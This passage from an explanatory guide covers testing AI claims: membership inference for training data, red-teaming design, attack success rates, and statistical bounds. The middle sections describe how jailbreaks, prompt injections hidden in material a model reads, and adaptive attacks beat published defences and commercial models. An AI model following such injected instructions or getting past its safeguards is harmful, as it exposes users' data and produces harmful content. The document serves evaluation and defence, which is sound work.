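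How much this matters depends on the accusation. If the publisher claims that the company used its writing without permission, a copy on another site may be just as relevant, and the test detected near-duplicates very well (AUC 0.98). If the claim is that the company's crawler ignored the publisher's robots.txt file, the test can't distinguish a forbidden visit from a visit to one of the other sites, but the crawl log can.

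### Planted markers

A publisher can create a fair comparison by planting a marker in its articles before putting them online. For example, it could pick a code at random from 10,000 possibilities, print it in the articles, and later measure the probability that the model gives to each of the 10,000 codes. If the articles were not in the training data, the printed code's rank is random. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of it ranking among the top *k* of *N* codes is then at most *k*/*N*, so it would reach the top 10 by luck at most once in 1,000 times.

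The bound does not depend on how the company trained the model or what else was in the data, as long as the publisher chose the code randomly and no copy reached the model another way. The publisher should deposit a hash of the code with a third party beforehand, or the company could say that the publisher picked the code after seeing the results.

Random choice can also strengthen a collection-level test. For each new article, the publisher could write two equally good versions and flip a coin to decide which to publish. If the model was trained on neither, the published version should score higher about half the time. Chance alone would produce a higher score for at least 60 out of 100 published versions only about 3% of the time.

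A single code in one article may leave too faint a trace to detect, so the publisher would have to repeat it, which makes it easier for the company's filters to remove. Subtler markers, such as invisible characters, may survive longer. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a dataset so that its word choices follow a secret statistical pattern. A model fine-tuned on the dataset tends to reproduce the pattern, which the owner can detect from the model's answers alone. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that steer a document's topics and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole text is paraphrased. But the paper bases its estimates of how detectable each marker is on earlier studies, so this figure needs confirmation on large models.

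None of these methods can help with the overdraft article from 2023, which contains no marker.

### Extracting memorised passages

The most persuasive evidence for an ordinary reader is a model that reproduces the disputed text. To test for this, called extraction, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. If a model that had never encountered the passage had a one-in-three chance of getting each of the next 50 words right, it would get all 50 right less than once in 10²³ attempts. Because a chance match is so unlikely, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence, provided that the passage is long and not something the model could easily work out, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

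*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that long passages of copyrighted books can be recovered from four commercial models despite the safeguards meant to prevent this. The finding matters in court because judges in two earlier rulings noted that authors had failed to produce compelling evidence of such copying.

The method finds only what a model has memorised, which may be a small part of its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a dataset of pirated books, and found that memorisation varied by book and by model. A model will probably not reproduce an article word for word if it appeared only once in the training data.

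*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaker resemblance. The model continues the opening of a text many times, and the test measures how many phrases the continuations share with the original. It needs no token probabilities, so it works on models that return only text. On one set of Wikipedia articles, in which members are older than non-members, its best AUC for two versions of GPT-3.5 was 0.64. Newer OpenAI models were harder to test.

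Nor does extraction reveal whether the company bought a text, pirated it or found it quoted on other websites, which only records can establish.

### When a test finds nothing

A company might commission one of these tests and present a negative result as proof that it did not use the publisher's work. For a single document, the result would mean almost nothing. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the overdraft article was in the training data. Using the rates from the OLMo 2 experiment, a failure to flag it lowers that probability to

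(0.5 × 0.962) / (0.5 × 0.962 + 0.5 × 0.99),

which is about 49%.

Collection-level tests also miss real training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested dataset inference on five of the datasets used to further train a small model. The method detected only two at the usual 5% significance level. A company could make detection harder still by paraphrasing texts before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that membership tests became much weaker when models were fine-tuned on paraphrased documents, although the models still learned the content.

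Shetty and colleagues propose a separate test for the absence of a dataset from a model's training data. The tester ranks the dataset's documents by how difficult they are for the target model, then does the same for a reference model known not to have been trained on them. Two models that were not trained on the dataset tend to produce similar rankings, while training on it changes the order. To estimate this change, the tester trains a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the target. If the target's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, the tester treats this as evidence that the target was not trained on the dataset.

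With a suitable reference model, the test correctly cleared models that had not been trained on any of eight datasets, and it did not clear the model trained on all eight. But with either of two smaller reference models, it wrongly cleared the model trained on all eight of using three of the four datasets tried. The test also assumes that a company used either all of a dataset or none of it, so it cannot decide the case of a company that trained on a tenth of the publisher's articles.

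To support a claim that it did not use the articles, the model company therefore needs a complete manifest that an assessor can search, and a training log or proof of training that connects the manifest to the model. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that transparent provenance is still the most reliable basis for such claims. A positive result from a well-designed test could still give an assessor or a court good reason to demand those records. Ertan and colleagues note that the court's decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a dispute over pirated books, rested entirely on documents and the company's own admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

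## Testing resistance to attack

Testing the bank's claim that outsiders cannot make its assistant reveal account details requires attacking the assistant and counting the successful attacks, which security specialists call red-teaming. Two competent teams can attack the same system and report very different results, because the results depend on what they attacked, how long they kept trying and what they counted as a success.

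### Designing the test

Testers first have to decide what they are attacking. For the leak claim this is the whole assistant, because the bare model has nothing to leak. Results for a model with and without its safeguards can differ widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8% of the adversarial prompts in one biological category when tested without its usual safeguards. But when the research non-profit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found no attack that worked reliably against GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards probably explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI's prompts came from software instructed to break its earlier models.

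The next step is the threat model, which has to state what the attacker knows about the system's defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers know every technical detail of a defence except secret credentials. Computer security specialists usually make this assumption because details tend to leak. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who sees only the replies and has to guess which defence is in use.

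Testers often get more access than the attacker they imitate. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's written reasoning and the internal policies of its safeguards, and testers from four outside firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so the time they take is a poor estimate of how long an attacker without it would need.

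The budget can be measured in messages, hours of expert work, computing power or money. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should not limit it artificially, because a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day. A smaller budget may still be realistic for the bank, because it can lock out anyone who sends thousands of suspicious messages.

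Testers need a definition of a successful attack that two people would apply in the same way. For the leak test, the bank could create fictitious customers whose balances and account numbers appear nowhere else, and search every reply for those details. This would also distinguish a real leak from an account number the model had invented. Harmful advice is harder to judge, because somebody has to decide whether a reply would really help. Testers usually give this job to another language model and check some of its decisions by hand. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks manually, in case some had merely fooled the scoring software.

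A system that refuses everything would pass any of these tests, so testers should also measure how often a system refuses harmless requests. The strongest defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tried raised wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on one model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on another. The harmless requests in that test were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer refusals.

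The testers' report should state all these choices, along with the version tested and the number of attempts. Deciding whether to publish the attacks is harder, because other researchers need them to repeat the test but criminals could also use them. Bayoumi and colleagues share the 664 attacks that beat their defended models only with researchers who request them.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate:

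attack success rate = confirmed successful attacks / attempts × 100%.

If 3 of 5,000 attempts on the bank's assistant produced a leak, the rate would be 0.06%. That rate would mean little unless the testers specified whether an attempt was one message, one conversation or an automated search that sent dozens of messages.

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts were independent, that chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the hostile instructions in one automated test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent.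 A defence that stops one message will probably stop similar ones, which lowers the chance, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it.

Testers can avoid the assumption by measuring success within a fixed number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra this way, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The per-attempt figure is useful for comparing versions of a system, but an assessor needs the cumulative figure to judge whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

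### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the system directly, for example by typing a message into a bank's app to make the assistant do something that the bank or the model company has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a source that the system reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a database record, and the user is innocent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow.

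Suppose a customer asks the assistant to summarise last month's payments, and one payment carries a reference that a stranger wrote. If that reference contains an instruction and the assistant follows it, the stranger has attacked the customer without opening the app. The threat model for the leak claim covers only people who type into the chat window, so it excludes this attack.

The two attacks also need different definitions of success. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but after a prompt injection the customer still wants the summary, so a system that stops working has failed in a different way. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the attacker's task succeeds, how often the system completes the user's task under attack, and how often it does so without an attack.

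Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. Bayoumi and colleagues treat jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection and call hostile text from other sources "indirect". OpenAI uses "direct" for users' attempts to override the instructions of the company running the service. An assessor who reads that a system resists prompt injection should check which kind the testers tried.

### Altered images

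Testing by deliberate attack came to machine learning through image classifiers. In the early 2010s, researchers found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. A picture is a grid of numbers, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate which small changes will increase the classifier's error most. Simple programs that needed little computing power found such changes far better than people could, and they regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

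Researchers learned from this to test a defence with an attack designed for it. Their tools worked less well on language models, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount and a small change of wording can have unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known program sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people often find better attacks by trial and error.

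### Fixed lists, automated attacks and human testers

A static test sends the system a list of attacks written in advance. It takes few resources to run and anyone with the list can repeat it, so it is a good way to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI used one in this way for Astra and found no material deterioration.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because they depend on where the prompts came from. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts in the biological category and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, but the prompts were written to break the earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise a familiar style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data. This makes Astra's high score more convincing, but not the size of its improvement over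 the earlier models.

In an automated adaptive attack, software writes an attack, observes the result and revises its next attempt. Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran 300 harmful requests from a public benchmark once each, then gave an attacking model up to ten attempts at each one. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights are public, the success rates were:

| Defence | Fixed list | Up to ten attempts |
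|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder to follow safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check of each reply | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The fixed list ranked the four defences correctly here but greatly overstated how much protection they gave. On the second model, from Meta's Llama family, it put two defences in the wrong order.

Repeated attempts helped the attacking model more than seeing the target's replies did. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacking model that never saw the replies still succeeded on 70 when the target had no defence and on 41 when it had the strongest defence. The attacking model was small, and a more capable one might learn more from the replies.

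He and colleagues found a similar gap for prompt injection. On one model, the most successful static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. They ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

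Human testers can invent approaches that no program has tried, and Nasr and colleagues consider them the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. But human testers are expensive and vary widely in skill, and a team cannot repeat a test exactly because its members remember what worked last time. An assessor with enough money would use all three methods, starting with the list, since there is little point in paying experts to find a weakness that is already public.

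### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences added instructions to the model's input, and others trained the model on examples of attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

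The team used four general methods: calculating attacks from the model's gradients, training an attacking model with rewards, running an automated search that made new attacks from earlier ones, and holding an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work. They kept each defence's original benchmark where they could and added others.

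Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of the input had let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in a benchmark, but the automated search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The human participants produced 265 successful attacks against one and 178 against the other. A third defence, which adds an optimised warning to the model's input, failed to stop 98% of the attacks from the reward-trained model.

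The original reports could not have revealed these weaknesses, even if every figure in them was accurate. Many defenders had tested with lists of attacks that predated the new defence and had worked on earlier models. Others had run standard attack programs without adapting them to the defence, often with little computing power. Both kinds of test measure whether a defence stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it. A strong defence and a weak one that only recognises familiar attacks would both show attack success rates near zero, so the result does little to help an assessor tell them apart. A document reviewer could recount the figure from the test log and find no error.

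The problem is worse when the designers use known attacks to build the defence. The optimised warning had been tuned against previously generated attacks and other automated ones, so it is unsurprising that it stopped attacks of the same kind.

The 12 defences may still be useful, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not set out to measure how much effort a real attacker would need to get past each one. A defence that turned a one-minute attack into a day's work would count as broken in this study, but the bank might still want it. The percentages also come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

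Later designers have responded by including adaptive attacks in their own tests. He et al. report that their new defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is much better evidence than a score on a fixed list of attacks, although the same people chose the attacks and built the defence.

### The Italian Institute's study of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a larger test on three of Anthropic's commercial models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud and malware to misinformation and child safety. Another language model, altered so that it would not refuse, wrote the attacks. It had black-box access, meaning it saw only the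 text that each model returned.

The tests used four kinds of attack. Fixed templates disguised a request, for example by encoding it. One-shot persuasion reworded the request once, without feedback. Iterative refinement revised a prompt after each refusal. Tree search developed several versions at once and dropped the weaker ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
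| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

An attempt in the first row is a whole tree search, which could send many prompts, while an attempt in the last row is a single prompt. This difference favours tree search, but not by enough to explain the gap. Each request went through six templates. Even if all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 had involved different requests, the templates would have succeeded on only 1% of the 7,826 requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

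Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones. That is true of the templates, but one-shot persuasion is also static, and it did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. A test that used only well-known templates would have missed the weakness to persuasion.

Averages also hide large differences between topics. In the two kinds of attack used on all three models, 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation succeeded against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was much weaker than the others on cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was the weakest on misinformation. The overall success rate depends on how many requests of each type the list contains, and that mix may not match what real attackers want.

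#### How the judges disagreed

During an attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. A panel of five models from different companies then judged the flagged replies, and an attack counted as successful if at least four of the models classified the reply as harmful.

The judges differed considerably in how many of the 6,840 replies they rated harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The first four agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of replies, but with Gemini on only 53% to 59%. The panel confirmed 3,217 successes, and Gemini can have voted for at most about 1,370 of them. In more than half of the confirmed cases, the rule therefore required all four other judges to vote that the reply was harmful.

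The number of votes required affects both the rates and the ranking of the models. Across tree search and persuasion together, the four-vote rule gives rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. If one vote were enough, the rates would be 10.39%, 4.45% and 9.91%, and Opus 4.8 would be the weakest model instead of Fable 5.1. If the panel had to be unanimous, they would be 1.37%, 0.82% and 4.11%. Fable 5 does best under all three rules, so its place in the ranking is more certain.

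Franco read some of the unanimous cases by hand. In about a fifth of the confirmed cases, the reply began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content, so a judge who read only the opening would have misjudged them. Nobody has checked a large sample of the panel's decisions. The panel reviewed only replies that the scoring model had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

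#### Refusals and empty replies

Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of these attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty reply cannot be harmful, so frequent empty replies lower a model's attack success rate.

When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search disappeared. Under persuasion, success rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

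The rate over all attempts is the better measure of how often attackers obtain harmful material, because they get none when the model doesn't reply. The rate among replies gives a better indication of what might happen if the company made the model less cautious, but the comparison is imperfect because the three models did not reply to the same prompts.

#### A different attacker

Fable 5.1 was added to the study some months after the other two. By then Franco had replaced the attacking model, Qwen3-32B, with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The model that scored branches during tree search had also changed. The higher success rates against Fable 5.1 could therefore reflect a weaker target, a better attacker or both.

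Franco gives several reasons to think that the new attacker does not explain the whole difference between the models. A better attacker should have raised success rates generally, but under tree search the rate for child safety fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Franco also contrasts the large gap under persuasion with a gap of "exactly zero" under tree search among attempts that drew a reply, but the paper's results for those attempts are 9.7% and 12.1%, which weakens the argument. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so. Franco claims only that Fable 5.1 is less resistant, and treats the size of the difference as uncertain.

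The study used no human experts, who would probably have found more weaknesses. It also did not reproduce the filters and monitoring that a company might add around a model, and these would have blocked some of the attacks.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. This can distinguish between systems that all fail eventually, which a success rate cannot do. AISI counts an attack only if it extracts answers nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

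AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them had become slower for some systems. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second. The expert could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but needed a new attack for the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

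These figures come from two systems and one heavily defended subject. On other subjects and other companies' systems, AISI's experts often needed much less time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Models with public weights are especially hard to protect, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters.

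In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The earlier test, which took more than seven hours, had a different subject, and the article does not describe how the team defined success, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened. The institute shares its findings with the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses, but it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can rarely examine such a result in detail.

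Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as testers automate more of the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested models with software that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. It calculated how much an attacker using this software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a combination that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

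The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that respond to refusals, so the test sets a minimum standard. This helps reconcile FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 with the 620 successes Franco recorded against the same model. Franco included adaptive attacks, counted each successful request separately and covered many subjects outside FAR.AI's test. On cybersecurity, which both tested, Franco's success rate against Fable 5 was only 0.28% for tree search and persuasion combined.

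Companies' own expert tests show how much the result depends on what the testers count as a successful attack. In the system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI reports that sustained work by experts made the model produce biological content that it should have withheld, but the surrounding safeguards blocked the serious cases that the testers had identified and verified. For GPT-6 Astra, the four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past its policies and considered how far the attack reduced the model's abilities. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the attacking models. The bank could not afford a search on that scale,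 so it would have to rely partly on the model company's tests and spend its own budget on testing its instructions, its filter and the connection to its customers' accounts, which only it can test.

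## What a passed attack test shows

Suppose the bank's testers make 5,000 attempts on the March version of the assistant and none produces a leak. The assistant has passed, but its true leak rate may still be above zero. The number of attempts limits how high that rate could plausibly be, and how the testers chose their attacks determines whose attempts that limit applies to.

### No successes in *n* attempts

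If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%, because with a higher success rate, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After 5,000 failed attempts, it is 0.06%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a general formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

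Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that the drug never causes the effect. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unobserved event look more common than it is. Thirty failed attempts give a bound of 10% even if the assistant cannot leak at all, so a high bound may mean only that the test was small.

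The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers reworded each of 50 ideas 100 times, and the filter treated all rewordings of an idea alike, the testers would have only 50 independent observations. The bound would then be about 6%, a hundred times higher than the one for 5,000 independent attempts.

### Whom the bound applies to

The rule of three assumes that future attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. Drug researchers can often defend a similar assumption about patients. It is harder to defend for attacks, because an attacker can study the test and look for attacks it did not cover.

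Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, shows how much a better attacker can change a result. Gray Swan's attack software made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios to get a model to follow instructions hidden in the material the model was reading. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. With the same model, scenarios and number of attempts, 19.47% succeeded. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, because it had been trained on the test scenarios and real attackers seldom know their target so well. Even so, nobody could have calculated the second result from the first.

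Changing the task can matter as much as changing the attacker. In Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model called Mythos Preview withstood all 8,000 attempts in the coding test, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.04%. When the same model browsed the web without safeguards, professional testers' attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts and in 19 of 129 scenarios.

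Selection can make a passed test look more general than it is. With the stronger software, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which gives a nominal upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate. But a safety classifier had diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and enough of those attacks succeeded to bring the overall rate to 56.87%. The 2,826 requests are good evidence about how Fable 5.1 handles the kind of request the classifier lets through, but they were not a random sample of the attacks. For a customer of the whole service, the relevant rate is 56.87%, or 12.80% after Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard against hidden instructions.

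### Many small chances

Three hundred failed attempts cannot rule out a 1% success rate. At that rate, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts and a 63% chance in 100. These figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate and *k* is the number of attempts.

The bank's 5,000 failed attempts are consistent with a leak rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 6% chance of causing a leak in 100 attempts and a 45% chance in 1,000. The chance of a leak is the same if 1,000 people make one attempt each. To keep the chance below 5% for an attacker with *k* attempts, the testers would need about 58 × *k* failed attempts. Even that assumes the attacker is no better than the testers.

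The formula is less accurate when some targets are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 1%. The formula then gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario. The actual chance is 10%, because attacks can succeed in only one of the ten scenarios.

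Published results follow this pattern. The table compares them with the results expected under independence. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the other two models from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success | If independent |
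|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Mythos 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.45% | 200 | 20% (8 of 40 scenarios) | 59% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, first attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% (7 of 40 scenarios) | 45% |

The formula overstates the danger in every row, but an adaptive attacker could break more scenarios in the two coding tests. Gray Swan had trained its software for those tests against earlier models and did not adapt it to the ones in the table. The average across all scenarios is also the wrong figure for a customer whose situation resembles a weak scenario.

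Testers who cannot run thousands of attempts sometimes extrapolate from a smaller number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, checked how well this works by running up to 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. One attack method randomly changed letters and capitals in the request. Another used a trained model to add text designed to break down a refusal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A test with one attempt per request would have wrongly ranked the trained model as the more effective attack.

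A simple extrapolation from 100 attempts predicted only 77.2% for the random changes. It used each request's observed success rate, so any request with no successes in 100 attempts counted as unbreakable. By the rule of three, such a request could have a success rate of up to 3%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

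unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where the testers estimate *α* from the first *n* attempts. If *α* were 0.5 and 20% of requests had survived 100 attempts, about 6% would survive 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this reduced the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7. The choice of curve matters more the further testers extrapolate, and Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this one, having found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

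### Rates, effort and guarantees

Testers can also report how much work an attack took, and for some systems they can prove that certain attacks are impossible.

| Form of result | What a clean test supports | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | At most about 3/*n* per attempt | How testers chose attacks and counted attempts |
| Effort to first success | More than the hours or money spent | Testers' skill, tools and prior knowledge |
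| Mathematical guarantee | No successful change within a defined region | Whether attackers have to stay in that region |

Effort is often easier to relate to a real attacker. A thief who wants one customer's balance will probably not spend thousands of dollars to find a leak, but a gang that could reuse the attack on every customer might. The UK's AI Security Institute reports how much time its experts spent, although Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric".

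A search that finds no working attack gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. If a team's chance of success were the same in every hour, 200 hours without a success would imply, with 95% confidence, that similar teams need at least 67 hours on average (the rule of three again, as 200/3). But the chance probably changes over time, since testers try familiar attacks first and understand the system better later. The effort needed for a first success can also mislead, because once somebody publishes a working attack, the next attacker needs almost none.

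### Certified robustness

A guarantee covers every input in a region, so it holds no matter who is attacking. Suppose a simple filter calculates 2*a* − 3*b* from two measurements of a message and blocks the message if the result is above zero. For *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the result is 0.3, so the filter blocks the message. If an attacker can shift each measurement by at most 0.05, the result can fall by at most 0.05 × (2 + 3) = 0.25, to 0.05. This shows that the filter will block every altered version without anyone having to test them. If the attacker can shift each measurement by 0.1, the result can fall to −0.2, and the guarantee no longer holds.

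Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to a whole neural network, which quickly requires too much computation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that randomised smoothing, a statistical technique, made it possible to certify large image classifiers that other methods could not handle.

In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the original picture this vote can withstand. If at least a share *p* of noisy copies would get the winning answer, no change smaller than

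*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and the classifier answers "cat" for 920 of 1,000 noisy copies. The true share is then at least 90% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so *R* is 0.64. An attacker could change a single number by almost 0.64 without affecting the answer. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers. If the attacker changed them all equally, *R* allows a shift of only about 0.0016 in each, which is less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

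This guarantee also depends on a random sample, but the software draws the noise itself, and the attacker cannot influence it. The theorem then extends the result from random noise to every deliberate change smaller than *R*, including changes nobody has thought of.

The guarantee applies only if the deployed system takes the vote, which could mean running the classifier a thousand times for each picture. It also covers only the stability of the answer, which may still be wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures against changes smaller than 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56% by also training the classifier on altered pictures. The guarantee may not cover a slight rotation that a person would hardly notice, because rotating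 a picture can change thousands of pixels by a lot.

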